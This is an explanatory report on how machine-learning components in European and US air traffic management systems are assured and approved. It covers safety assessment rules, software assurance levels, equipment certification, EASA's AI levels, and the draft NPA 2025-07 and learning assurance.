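# Certifying machine learning components in air traffic management systems

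## Learned components in air traffic management and how ground systems are approved

Air traffic management (ATM) covers the services and ground systems that keep aircraft separated, manage airspace and balance traffic against capacity. Most ATM software follows rules that engineers wrote. A learned component is a part of an ATM system whose input-output behaviour comes from fitting a model to data by machine learning instead of from hand-written rules. Before ground software enters service, its owner must supply assurance, which is the planned work and evidence that justify confidence that the system meets its safety requirements. The usual methods of producing that evidence were developed for hand-written software and suit learned components poorly.

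### What air traffic management does, and who does it

Controllers follow each flight on a surveillance display and issue headings, speeds and levels to maintain separation, a minimum distance between aircraft that is commonly five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically in cruise. Area controllers provide separation en route, approach controllers provide it for traffic climbing out of or descending into an airport, and tower controllers do the equivalent job on and around the runway. Sequencing means ordering and spacing arrivals or departures so that a runway can handle them. Flow management staff work hours ahead, comparing the number of flights due to enter a sector (the block of airspace handled by one controller or a pair) with the number those controllers can safely take. Where demand is too high, they delay flights on the ground or reroute them.

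An air navigation service provider, such as DFS in Germany or NATS in the United Kingdom, runs these services in a given airspace. The intergovernmental organisation EUROCONTROL coordinates flow across Europe as the Network Manager. In the United States the provider is part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

All of these people work through software. Flight data processing stores every flight's plan and predicts where the aircraft will be. Surveillance data processing merges radar and other position reports into one track per aircraft. Safety nets sound an alert when two tracks are about to come too close, and arrival and departure management tools propose the order in which aircraft land and take off. Most learned components replace one of these systems or add to it.

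| Learned component | Takes in | Puts out | What a failure could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectory predictor | Flight plan, current track, aircraft type, forecast wind | Expected position, height and time along the route | Hide a coming conflict from the controller, or show a false one |
| Speech recogniser | Radio audio, callsigns of the flights in the sector | A transcript and a structured command (callsign, "descend", level) | Put a wrong level into the flight data, or miss a pilot's faulty readback |
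| Runway camera monitor | Video of the runway and its exits | A signal that the landed aircraft has left the runway | Prompt a landing clearance while the runway is still occupied |
| Congestion forecaster | Schedules, filed flight plans, weather forecasts | Expected number of flights per sector and hour | Cause needless ground delay, or overload a controller |
| Conflict-resolution adviser | The current traffic picture | A proposed change of heading, speed or level | Solve one conflict and create another |

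Learned components in air traffic management differ a good deal in maturity. EUROCONTROL's centre in Maastricht uses machine-learned route predictions in its daily planning. In 2019, NATS began a trial at Heathrow of a runway camera monitor for days when low cloud hides the runway from the tower. The German Aerospace Center and its partners tried speech recognition on controllers' radio traffic from Vienna and Prague. Conflict-resolution advisers are mostly still in research. *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* (Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues) lists MAHALO, a European project on such advisers, among several projects that aim to ease controllers' decisions. The FAA is rolling out an advisory tool called SMART.

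The last column of the table depends heavily on how the output is used. A two-minute error in a predicted trajectory does little harm in a flow manager's hourly traffic count, but it can matter very much in a tool that warns of conflicts. Lanzi and colleagues argue more generally that safety is not a property of an AI component alone, because the component's effect depends on the systems, people, procedures and conditions around it. Any approval scheme therefore has to assess the component in the setting where it will be used.

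### How a model learns, and what its test results refer to

A model is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters. A neural network can have millions of them. Suppose the task is to predict how long an arriving flight will take to land once it is 100 nautical miles from the airport. Each training example pairs an input $x_i$ (position, speed, aircraft type, wind) with the true answer $y_i$ (the minutes the flight actually took). A loss function $L$ measures how wrong a prediction is, for instance by squaring the difference. Training then adjusts $\theta$, in many small steps, to bring down the average loss over the $n$ examples:

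$$\hat R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This is supervised learning. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, written with NASA, describes two other kinds. In unsupervised learning, the algorithm looks for structure in data that are not labeled with correct answers. In reinforcement learning, it receives feedback on its responses but is not given the correct answer when it is wrong.

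A large enough model can memorise its training examples, so a low training error is weak evidence that it will perform well on new data. Engineers therefore hold some data back and measure the error on that. If flights from the same afternoon are in both the training and the test data, they share the same wind and runway queue, and the test will make the model look better than it is. Splitting the data by whole days is safer. The FAA's plan includes research into keeping training data separate from test data and from the data an applicant uses to demonstrate compliance.

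What the test error estimates is the average error over the *distribution* $D$: the pattern of probabilities with which inputs and answers turn up.

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

For the arrival predictor, $D$ might be the arrivals at one airport over two ordinary years, with their mix of aircraft types, winds and runway directions. If that mix changes, the old test result no longer applies to the traffic the controller sees.

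The *operational design domain* (ODD) is a written description of the conditions in which the designers intend a learned component to work. For the same predictor, it could cover jet and turboprop arrivals within 150 nautical miles of this airport, in either runway direction, with surface wind up to 35 knots and with surveillance and wind data less than a set number of minutes old. People write the ODD and can check most of its limits one at a time.

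An input is *out of distribution* (OOD) when it is unlike the training data. In spring 2020, for example, passenger traffic collapsed on a continental scale within weeks, and the few remaining flights met almost no queues. A predictor's training data from 2018 and 2019 would have contained almost no similar conditions.

The ODD and the training distribution have different boundaries, so checking the ODD's limits misses two kinds of case. First, a turboprop arriving in a 34-knot wind from an unusual direction meets every condition of the ODD above, but the training data may contain no flight like it. Second, if a taxiway closure slows the runway and the model has no input for taxiways, all its inputs look ordinary while its outputs are wrong.

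### How a provider wins approval for a change in the EU

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017) sets the basic requirements for changes to a provider's functional system, the combination of people, procedures and equipment that delivers a service. A provider that plans to change any part of this system must notify its competent authority, usually the national aviation authority, and inform the other providers the change affects. It must also produce a safety argument for the change, whether or not the authority decides to review it. If the authority does review it, the parts under review can't enter service until the authority approves the argument.

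Air traffic service providers use a safety assessment to argue that a change is safe. The provider first identifies hazards. If the change is a speech recogniser that enters cleared levels into the flight data, one hazard is that it enters a wrong level, which the conflict tools then use. The provider sets safety criteria and estimates how often the hazard would arise and how bad the effects would be. If the risk is too high, it adds a mitigation, such as having the controller confirm each entry. It verifies that the change meets the criteria and specifies what it will monitor in service to show that the change still meets them. The assessment has to cover interactions with the rest of the system, the transition into service and any planned degraded modes.

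The European Commission requires the safety criteria to be specific and verifiable, each expressed as a quantitative level of risk or another measure related to risk. A system that meets all of them must be predicted to be as safe after the change as before, unless the provider can justify a reduction in safety. These requirements don't refer to how the software was produced, so a learned component with a known error rate can in principle be included in the risk calculation like any other component with a known failure rate.

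Providers of other services, such as surveillance or weather data, must instead carry out a "safety support assessment" showing that the service will behave "only as specified in the specified context". This requirement is arguably harder for a learned component to meet than a risk target, because it depends on having a specification that defines what the component may do.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) provides the detail in acceptable means of compliance (AMC), which are non-binding and show one accepted way to meet a rule, and in guidance material (GM). Under EASA's *Annex IV to ED Decision 2017/001/R* (2017), the provider documents its argument in a safety case and traces every safety requirement from the criteria down to the design level at which it is met. EASA's example of a safety requirement for equipment specifies "the complete behaviour" within the scope of the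 change, including functions, accuracy, timing, capacity and robustness to abnormal conditions.

Engineers trace requirements through a system because, according to EASA, they can almost never verify the whole system to an acceptable level of confidence by examining only its interface with users. They instead divide it into parts and set requirements for each one, continuing until the parts are small enough to verify by testing. They then combine the verified parts into larger units, using other verification techniques where full testing is impossible.

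### Assurance levels and the software standards

Software has its own guidance. Regulation (EC) No 482/2008 required providers to have a detailed software safety assurance system until Regulation 2017/373 replaced it. According to EASA's *Software assurance level requirements for safety (support) assessment of changes* (2019), members of the EU's Single Sky Committee and others warned that dropping these requirements would leave a gap. EASA responded by moving most of the old provisions into acceptable means of compliance (AMC) and guidance. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply, and a provider that prefers another method may propose it if it can show that the method meets the same safety objective.

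EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ATS* (2019) sets out what a provider's software evidence has to demonstrate. The software requirements must be correct and complete. Each requirement must trace to a higher one or have its own justification, and must be tied to the level of design at which the evidence shows that the software satisfies it. The implementation must contain no functions that adversely affect safety. The software must meet its requirements for function, timing, accuracy, capacity and robustness, and the verification must itself be correct and complete.

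How much of this work a component needs depends on its assurance level, which reflects how severe a failure could be. In European ground systems, this is usually called the software assurance level (SWAL). EASA advises providers to set it by the worst credible effect of a malfunction or failure, combined with the likelihood of that effect and with allowance for defences in the architecture and procedures. Higher levels have more objectives, and more of them require verification by someone other than the developer. If the provider cannot show that components are independent, they all take the level of the most critical one. A single learned predictor that feeds both an arrival manager and a conflict warning tool takes the level required by the more critical use.

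Providers usually base their process on an industry standard. The main one is ED-109A, *Software Integrity Assurance Considerations for Communication, Navigation, Surveillance and Air Traffic Management* (2012), from EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics. EUROCAE's American counterpart, RTCA, publishes the same guidance as DO-278A. ED-109A has six assurance levels, from AL1, the most demanding, to AL6. LDRA, a vendor of software testing tools, matches AL1 to failures with catastrophic effects, AL2 to hazardous, AL3 to major, AL5 to minor and AL6 to none. AL4 falls between major and minor and has no counterpart in the five-level scale for airborne software. The other common choice is EUROCAE's ED-153, *Guidelines for ANS Software Safety Assurance* (2009), which has four levels, SWAL1 to SWAL4. EASA advises against mixing provisions from different standards because each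 standards group validated its own standard only as a whole.

ED-109A also comes with supplements for particular techniques. EASA's guidance lists three, covering formal methods, object-oriented technology and model-based development, but none for machine learning.

### Certificates for the equipment itself

In 2023 the EU added a second layer of regulation, which applies to the product as well as to the provider's use of it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1768* (2023) sorts equipment for air traffic management and air navigation services ("ATM/ANS" in EU law) into three classes.

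- EASA itself issues a *certificate* for equipment that supports controller–pilot communications, and for equipment that supports air traffic control in separating aircraft or preventing collisions.
- An approved manufacturer issues a *declaration of design compliance* for ground-to-ground communications, navigation and surveillance equipment.
- The provider that installs the equipment, or an approved manufacturer at its request, issues a *statement of compliance* for the remaining equipment that supports air traffic services, flow management, weather and similar services.

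The companion Regulation 2023/1769 governs the approval of organisations that design or produce this equipment. Under EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-DPO.OR* (2024), such an organisation classes a design change as major if it introduces new technologies or techniques in design or verification. Replacing a hand-written predictor with a learned one would surely qualify. A major change requires a new certificate or a new declaration. Retraining an existing model is harder to classify because it may not change any code. However, it also meets EASA's description of a major change if the new parameters significantly alter a software function and require the maker to verify it again.

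Classifying a given tool is harder than the legal text suggests. *Information Session on NPA2025-06* (Garcia-Chico, 2025) presents the classification that EASA proposed as guidance. Flight data processing, surveillance data processing and safety nets need a certificate. Arrival managers, departure managers and the local positions from which staff manage traffic flow need only a statement of compliance. If one piece of equipment combines functions from different classes, the strictest class applies to the whole. The same learned trajectory predictor would therefore need certification by EASA as part of flight data processing, but only a statement issued by the provider itself as part of an arrival manager. This is defensible, since an arrival manager's advice still passes through a controller who is separating the traffic, but it means that the tools where machine learning is easiest to introduce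 get the lightest product check.

Garcia-Chico also described functions that a manufacturer adds beyond those the certificate covers. The manufacturer does not have to demonstrate that these functions comply with EASA's specifications, only that they do not interfere with or harm the certified functions. A manufacturer could plausibly add a learned advisory feature on those terms.

The new system is still being phased in. Until 12 September 2028, even equipment in the certificate class may enter operation on a statement of compliance. From the next day, the European Commission will treat that equipment as certified unless EASA finds, in an evaluation due by September 2030, that it falls short. A learned component going into a conflict warning tool today can therefore enter operation years before EASA examines the product. The technical specifications are also unsettled. EUROCAE's *New Publication*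 (2026), a notice from January, introduced ER-049, a review of how well existing EUROCAE standards support the new regime and where further standards are needed.

A certificate for the product does not replace the provider's own assessment. EASA confirmed in an answer published in April 2024 that the provider remains responsible for notifying changes to its functional system, even when they result from a minor update that the manufacturer was entitled to make on its own.

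### The United States, and the separate route for aircraft

The European arrangement assumes at least two parties, a provider that makes the argument and an authority that can refuse it. In the United States, the FAA fills both roles. Its Air Traffic Organization buys, runs and maintains the ground systems, and another FAA office oversees that organization's safety. The agency approves new systems through its own acquisition and safety management process, which has no equivalent of the EASA product certificate. It uses the same software standard as Europe, DO-278A, and describes this and DO-178C, the counterpart for airborne software, as its primary method of ensuring rigour in software design. Because the FAA fills both roles, it can adapt its process without waiting for legislation, but it also has less outside pressure to document its reasons.

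Regulation 2023/1768 excludes airborne constituents, which come under the EU's rules for certifying aircraft and their parts. Under those rules, a manufacturer applies for approval of a design, and EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) describes an acceptable way to handle the software. The ground and airborne routes share much of their vocabulary, and ED-109A is closely related to the airborne standard, but an approval under one route does not carry over to the other. Much research on assuring neural networks concerns airborne functions, and anyone applying it to ground systems has to justify doing so each time.

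### Where learned components break the scheme

The FAA's research plan lists several problems with existing standards. They require deterministic, repeatable results, complete traceability of requirements and comprehensive tests over typical input ranges, and they do not cover training and test data. The determinism problem applies to models that continue to learn in service, but the plan assumes that developers lock the algorithm before deployment. A frozen model, whose parameters do not change in service, gives the same output for the same input, apart from small rounding effects on some hardware. Freezing the model therefore mostly solves the repeatability problem, but not the problems with traceability, testing and data.

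A provider can write a requirement for a learned arrival predictor, such as an error below 30 seconds for 95% of flights in the operational design domain (ODD). EASA's guidance calls for this form. In its example, an accuracy criterion of "5 m" is incomplete without a reliability figure, because nothing stays within 5 metres every time. But many different functions satisfy the arrival predictor's requirement, and they differ in which flights have larger errors. The training data and the choices made during training determine which of these functions the provider gets. Part of the requirement is therefore in a dataset that nobody reviewed as a requirement, and a mislabelled month of radar data has the same effect as a wrong sentence in a specification.

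In hand-written software, an engineer can trace a requirement such as "descending aircraft shall use the forecast wind at their level" to a module and a few lines of code, but traceability stops earlier in a neural network because no single parameter corresponds to that requirement. Conventional trajectory predictors also use coefficients fitted to aircraft performance data, but each has a physical meaning, such as drag or fuel flow, and an engineer can check it alone. The decomposition in EASA's guidance ends at elements that testing can verify. With a learned component, it has to end at the component itself, which has no smaller parts to place requirements on and may be far too complicated to verify by testing.

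**Code coverage.** Under ED-109A, engineers derive tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. At AL3 the tests must reach every statement and at AL2 every outcome of every decision. At AL1 they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. A gap is informative: a test is missing, or a requirement is, or the code has no business being there. Now consider a small network with one hidden layer,

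$$f(x) = W_2 \max(0,\; W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The program that computes the network's output multiplies, adds, replaces negative numbers with zero, then multiplies and adds again. One test input can run every statement and give 100% coverage, and it would do the same if the weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ were random numbers, even though the weights determine how the network behaves. Each hidden unit is either zero or active for a given input, so 100 units allow up to $2^{100}$ patterns, about $10^{30}$. Many of these are geometrically impossible, particularly when there are few inputs, but usually far more remain than any test campaign could cover. Statement coverage still helps catch faults in the program around the network, but it provides almost no evidence about the network's behaviour.

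Ordinary software testing relies on grouping inputs. If the code treats all aircraft between 10,000 and 20,000 feet through the same branch, a few tests inside the band and at its edges can stand for the rest. Hand-written software can also change its output abruptly, but it does so at thresholds that a reviewer can find by reading the code. A reviewer can't find the equivalent points in a neural network by reading it. Since 2013, researchers have shown repeatedly that image classifiers can change their answer when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. If each of six layers can stretch the difference between two inputs by a factor of up to 3, the whole network can stretch it by up to $3^6 = 729$. Most inputs come nowhere near that ceiling, but a passed test at one point gives no guarantee about nearby points unless someone has established a much tighter limit.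 In air traffic management, radar noise or a new microphone in the tower can disturb the input enough to matter, even without an attacker.

The idea of failure used in traditional safety assessment also fits machine learning poorly. Lanzi and colleagues observe that traditional assessment, for which their main example is the aircraft systems method ARP4761, grew out of methods for physical components, whose breakdowns engineers can count. A learned component can give a wrong answer even when every part of it works exactly as built. They also note that the old methods already did not work well for ordinary software and human factors, so machine learning worsens an existing weakness.

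Learned components can still be legal in European ground systems, because the binding regulation requires a valid argument about risk and the software provisions that fit these components poorly are non-binding. A provider can propose another means of compliance now, without waiting for EASA's planned AI rules, if it can persuade its authority. The existing guidance contains a partial precedent. For commercial off-the-shelf and previously developed software, where the normal process cannot apply, EASA allows other means of gaining confidence. If those still leave too little assurance, the provider has to add mitigations that reduce the impact of specific failures. EASA's examples are the system's architecture, experience in service and monitoring.

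## EASA's case for dedicated AI rules

A European provider can already put a machine learning component into service if it can show that the change is safe enough. EASA still wants specific rules for AI because it thinks the existing process leaves out important evidence. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) cited the limits of traceable requirements and the influence of training data on a model's behaviour. It also warned that performance may change with the operating context, the quality of incoming data or model updates, and that users may trust the outputs too much or too little.

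Some of these problems also occur in conventional software. Controllers can over-trust alerts from hand-written software, and a conventional trajectory predictor is less accurate when its wind data are poor. Training data are a harder problem because the current standards do not cover them.

EASA expects the same level of safety from learned components as from other equipment. It says that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", and that developers need additional evidence and controls to show that a learned component meets them. The amount of evidence should match the risk and how far people rely on the output. EASA applies the same reasoning to AI tools that organisations use in their own work. For example, a provider's learned tool for labelling radio recordings may need no qualification (formal evidence that its output can be trusted) if staff independently check every label. The tool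 does need qualification if they check only one label in ten and the rest go into a safety-related system.

### How the AI Act reaches air traffic management

EASA also has a legal reason to write AI rules. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers AI in all sectors. Its requirements for high-risk systems, set out in Chapter III, Section 2, cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

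In aviation, these requirements apply indirectly, through the sector's own rules, whereas for many other regulated products they apply directly to the company that puts the system on the market. Article 108 of the Act amends the aviation Basic Regulation, (EU) 2018/1139, which gives EASA its powers. The amendment requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account whenever it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components in airworthiness, unmanned aircraft, or air traffic management and air navigation services (ATM/ANS).

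A provider buying a learned conflict warning tool will therefore have to comply with an aviation rule whose drafters had to consider the Act's article on data governance, rather than with the article itself. According to EASA's *MAB Minutes of the Meeting* (2025), from a November 2025 session with member states, EASA wants aviation-specific rules partly so that the industry does not have to comply with the broader Act. It is also working with the Commission to extend Article 108 to further domains, such as continuing airworthiness.

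The phrase "safety component" leaves some borderline cases. A conflict warning tool is clearly a safety component. A congestion forecaster exists mainly for efficiency, but a forecast that is too low could overload a controller, so a provider could argue for or against classifying it as a safety component.

### From the first roadmap to a formal proposal

EASA set up an AI task force in October 2018 and published its first AI roadmap in February 2020. In December 2021, it published a concept paper with guidance for machine learning that assists a human user. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) widened the scope beyond machine learning to include other kinds of AI, partly because aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants away from machine learning and back to systems that reason from explicit rules and knowledge. The second version of the concept paper, issued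 in March 2024, added guidance for systems that act alongside a human.

None of these documents is law, but by 2023 EASA was applying the first two concept papers to real projects through *special conditions*. These are extra requirements for a particular certification project with features that the published specifications do not address.

EASA then opened rulemaking task RMT.0742 to turn this guidance into a regulatory framework. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* divides the work into four subtasks:

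1. a general framework for trustworthy AI that responds to the AI Act;
2. generic acceptable means of compliance (AMC) and guidance to go with it;
3. changes to the rules of the domains named in Article 108;
4. changes to the rules of other domains, such as aerodromes.

The list of rules to amend has 17 entries. For air traffic management, it includes the rules for service providers in Regulation 2017/373, both regulations on ground equipment, and the regulation on controller licences.

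EASA originally planned a "Part-AI". In EU aviation law, a Part is normally an annex of binding requirements. The minutes from November 2025 record that EASA had dropped this plan in favour of *detailed specifications*, which it calls a "soft law approach". EASA said this would link aviation to the AI Act, keep the flexibility the sector needs, and use existing approval and oversight processes. The choice also fits a wider policy. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) makes simplification a priority, and the agency expects this to reduce the number of EASA Opinions, which propose binding rules to the Commission.

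### What NPA 2025-07 proposes

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI. The NPA, a draft for public comment, contains specifications for "AI trustworthiness" that are not tied to any one aviation domain. EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety and to benefit innovation and efficiency.

The specifications carry the prefix DS.AI. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website about drone rules, describes four of them:

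- **DS.AI.010** sets the scope.
- **DS.AI.040** covers the organisation's own process for meeting the specifications and the documents that show it has done so.
- **DS.AI.130** covers risk assessment.
- **DS.AI.170** covers human-centred design, including explanations that the user can act on.

EASA gave more detail in statements to a training-industry magazine, published in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. An organisation would define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that its training, validation and test data represent them. It would keep those datasets independent of one another and record where the data came from. Once the system was in service, the organisation would monitor measurable performance indicators for deviations. Much of this belongs to learning assurance, EASA's term for the assurance activities that cover data, training and the trained model.

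The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them. According to 120magl, it excludes:

- systems whose failure could be catastrophic;
- systems that go on learning in service;
- hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with explicit rules or knowledge, where the safety impact is high;
- AI tools that verify other work without an independent human check.

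Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA intends to extend the framework later to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrid AI and generative AI. Many experimental conflict-resolution advisers use reinforcement learning, so the first proposal does not cover them, even if a controller approves every instruction. It does not cover assistants built on large language models either. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, give language models as an example of hybrid AI.

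EASA holds that learning should take place offline and reach the operational system through controlled, documented updates. A speech recogniser, runway camera monitor or arrival predictor would normally fit this approach if its developers train it on recorded data and freeze it before use, but an arrival predictor that adjusted itself after every landing would not.

The NPA is still a draft, and the final version will be soft law, so it is misleading to describe its contents as things that organisations "must" do, as commentators often do. The AI Act's instruction to the Commission is binding, and so are the existing regulations on providers and equipment. An adopted specification would rank below these, as a standard that EASA or a national authority can use to judge an application. It could still have a lot of influence in practice, because an applicant that chose another method would have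 to convince the authority that its method was just as good.

### AI levels 1A to 3B

EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by how much they decide or do for the human user. Level 0 covers AI that processes information but has no direct user and no link to a decision, such as a model that sorts archived radar tracks for a monthly report. The other three levels each have two sublevels. The table applies the levels to air traffic management with illustrative examples.

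| Level | Who decides and acts | Example in air traffic management | Covered by NPA 2025-07 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A, augmentation | The AI supplies information and the human decides | A predictor draws each flight's expected route on the controller's display | Yes |
| 1B, decision support | The AI suggests options and the human chooses | An adviser proposes two headings that would solve a conflict | Yes |
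| 2A, cooperation | The AI carries out tasks the human has given it, under oversight | A speech recogniser enters cleared levels in the flight data while the controller watches | Yes |
| 2B, collaboration | The AI and the human share a task and divide the work as they go | A system handles routine overflights and passes difficult ones to the controller | Yes |
| 3A, advanced automation | The AI decides and acts, and a human can override it | A system separates all traffic in a quiet sector at night, with a supervisor on call | No |
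| 3B, advanced automation | The AI decides and acts, and no human can override it | A system resolves conflicts between delivery drones in seconds | No |

The level depends as much on how people use the model as on the model itself. If the speech recogniser only displays a transcript, it is Level 1A. If it enters the cleared flight level by itself, it is Level 2A. Requiring the controller to confirm each entry would bring it back to Level 1, so a provider can lower the level by changing only the procedure.

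Level 3 is still at the guidance stage. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, covering Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules), and took comments until 12 August. EASA noted that in some Level 3 operations the human user may be remote or absent.

### How the level and the assurance level combine

The AI level describes the system's authority but not how much harm a failure could do, so EASA uses safety impact as a second criterion, as it does for conventional systems. According to 120magl's account of DS.AI.130, the organisation places each hazard in one of five classes, from H1 (fatalities) to H5 (no impact), and estimates its likelihood. The resulting risk determines an assurance level between AL2 and AL6. The article suggests that an automated taxiing system might have an H3 hazard and need AL3,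 with rigorous testing and a fallback procedure.

This range omits AL1, which ED-109A reserves for catastrophic failures. The omission is consistent with the exclusion in DS.AI.010. EASA told Halldale that it had deliberately limited criticality at first. How much this limit excludes in air traffic management depends on the hazard analysis. A missed conflict could lead to a collision, but a controller or the aircraft's own collision avoidance system may still prevent one. If the provider can justify taking these defences into account, a machine learning tool that detects conflicts may be classified below catastrophic.

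The likelihood scale uses hours of operation, and "extremely improbable" means less than once in a billion hours. A control centre with 30 sectors open day and night accumulates about 263,000 sector-hours a year. If the provider counts sector-hours, one event in a billion hours is one event in about 3,800 years at that centre.

A higher assurance level mostly adds work on the component itself, while a higher AI level mostly adds work on how it fits with the people using it. A congestion forecaster and a conflict-resolution adviser are both Level 1 systems, but the adviser would normally need the higher assurance level. If the adviser could also issue some instructions itself, it would move to Level 2. The worst hazard may be the same, but the designers would also have to show that the controller and the system interpret the traffic the same way, that each keeps track of which tasks the other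 has, and that the controller can recover from errors. Waller's slides also list the risk of de-skilling, which is a concern for a controller who rarely has to solve a conflict unaided.

### Objections and EASA's replies

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, objects to Level 2 in principle. In its comments to Halldale, it insisted that humans remain "the sole decision-making authority" and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. This position conflicts directly with EASA's definition of Level 2, which includes automatic decisions and actions under human oversight. The ECA also named air traffic control among the areas where AI should meet the same standards as any other system.

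The ECA also considers a "black box" unsuitable if people cannot understand or track its processing. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks, including one that only displays an arrival time. EASA asks only for an explanation suited to the user and the situation, plus evidence about the data and the model's performance. EASA's approach seems more reasonable for a low-consequence display, but the ECA has a stronger case when a system issues clearances, because a controller who doesn't know why the system chose a heading will find it hard to judge in time whether to intervene. EASA partly accepts this, writing in its 2026 paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

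Member states raised more practical concerns at the November 2025 meeting. Spain worried about the workload for national aviation authorities and the need to train inspectors in AI. EASA replied that it was currently focusing on design rather than on national authorities, although later extensions might require training. This answer suits aircraft better than air traffic management, because EASA certifies aircraft designs itself. For ground tools that need no EASA certificate, such as arrival managers, a national inspector may be the only outside reviewer.

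Cyprus said AI was changing so quickly that the rules might be out of date by 2027. EASA answered that it was trying to speed up the process and was issuing special conditions in the meantime. Special conditions let EASA respond quickly, but only in its own certification projects.

Another difficulty is the amount of work required, particularly to prove that the data cover the operational design domain (ODD). EASA's concept paper suggests dividing the operating conditions into small blocks, called hypercubes, and checking the data in each. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls this a "significant engineering hurdle" when there are many dimensions. An arrival predictor with eight inputs, each divided into ten bands, has $10^8$ blocks. An airport with 250,000 arrivals a year could fill at most 0.5% of them in two years. Many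 blocks describe impossible flights, such as a turboprop at a jet's cruising speed, but someone has to identify them. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), researchers at the German Aerospace Center complain that EASA makes the ODD central to learning assurance but gives developers no further guidance on how to define it.

AI rules for ground equipment would also overlap with existing ones. A conflict warning tool that uses machine learning already falls under both the equipment rules and the provider's safety argument. AI specifications would add a third layer while the equipment rules are still changing. EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025) proposes new AMC and guidance for certifying ground equipment, based on early experience with the regime. EASA's general approach to overlap is to bring AI into each domain's existing rules, mostly through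 guidance, instead of creating a separate AI approval. This could avoid duplication if the guidance makes clear which evidence serves both purposes. EASA has yet to propose that guidance for air traffic management.

### The position in late 2026 and what a provider can get approved

EASA set a deadline of 10 February 2026 for comments on NPA 2025-07, but comments closed in March. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, as of 10 September, EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to comments. EASA had also not yet published the second NPA, planned for 2026, which would extend the framework to the rules for ATM/ANS and other domains.

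In November 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposed a package to simplify the AI Act that would also amend the aviation Basic Regulation. The package would delay the start of the high-risk obligations for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest. The delay matters less to an air navigation service provider than to a maker of lifts or medical devices, because Article 108 of the Act places its duty on the Commission as rule-maker. The provider's deadline will come from the aviation rules.

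For now, a provider can get a learned component approved through the ordinary process for changes to its functional system. The best candidates are frozen Level 1 tools whose errors have limited effects or are easy for a controller to catch, such as a congestion forecaster or an arrival-time predictor. The provider can use EASA's concept paper to structure its evidence, but the authority does not have to accept that evidence as sufficient.

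The provider rules do not forbid a Level 2 tool, such as a speech recogniser that enters flight levels by itself. The provider would have to justify both the model and the division of work with the controller, using guidance that has no legal force. People in the industry disagree about how soon such approvals will come. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals for Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none for Level 3B until 2050. EASA has been more optimistic about Level 1. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said the framework would allow a first certification in 2025.

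EASA does not issue a general certificate stating that a model is trustworthy, and following the draft DS.AI specifications does not give a provider a presumption of compliance. A model that keeps learning in service is unlikely to be approved, because EASA does not allow such learning in certified environments and, under the provider rules, each significant change in the model's behaviour could count as a new change to notify and assess. A learned system that separates aircraft without a controller has no established route to approval, since Level 3 guidance is still in draft and the first NPA does not cover Level 3.

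## Learning assurance, step by step

The software standards for ground systems do not cover training data, and learning assurance is EASA's attempt to fill that gap. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) gives EASA's definition of learning assurance as planned, systematic work to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The finished component should meet its requirements, perform about as well on new inputs as it did in development (generalisation), and keep working with noisy inputs or in bad conditions (robustness). Like conventional software assurance, learning assurance is largely an argument about process. Nobody can find the errors in a neural network by reading it, so developers look for them at each point where people or tools could have introduced them.

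EASA developed the method with Daedalean, a Swiss startup working on neural networks for aircraft. Their first joint study, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), came out in 2020, and Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* credits it with defining the learning assurance framework. The study's test case was a camera system that guides a landing aircraft. CoDANN II followed in 2021 and covered running the trained model on its final hardware, explainability and safety assessment. EASA used this work in its concept paper, whose second issue splits the method into numbered objectives and suggests ways to meet many of them. Many of the suggestions are about images, which reflects the method's airborne origin. Two of the use cases in the annexes come from air traffic management, one on predicting climb and descent rates and the other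 on time-based spacing of arrivals.

### The W-shaped process and an example

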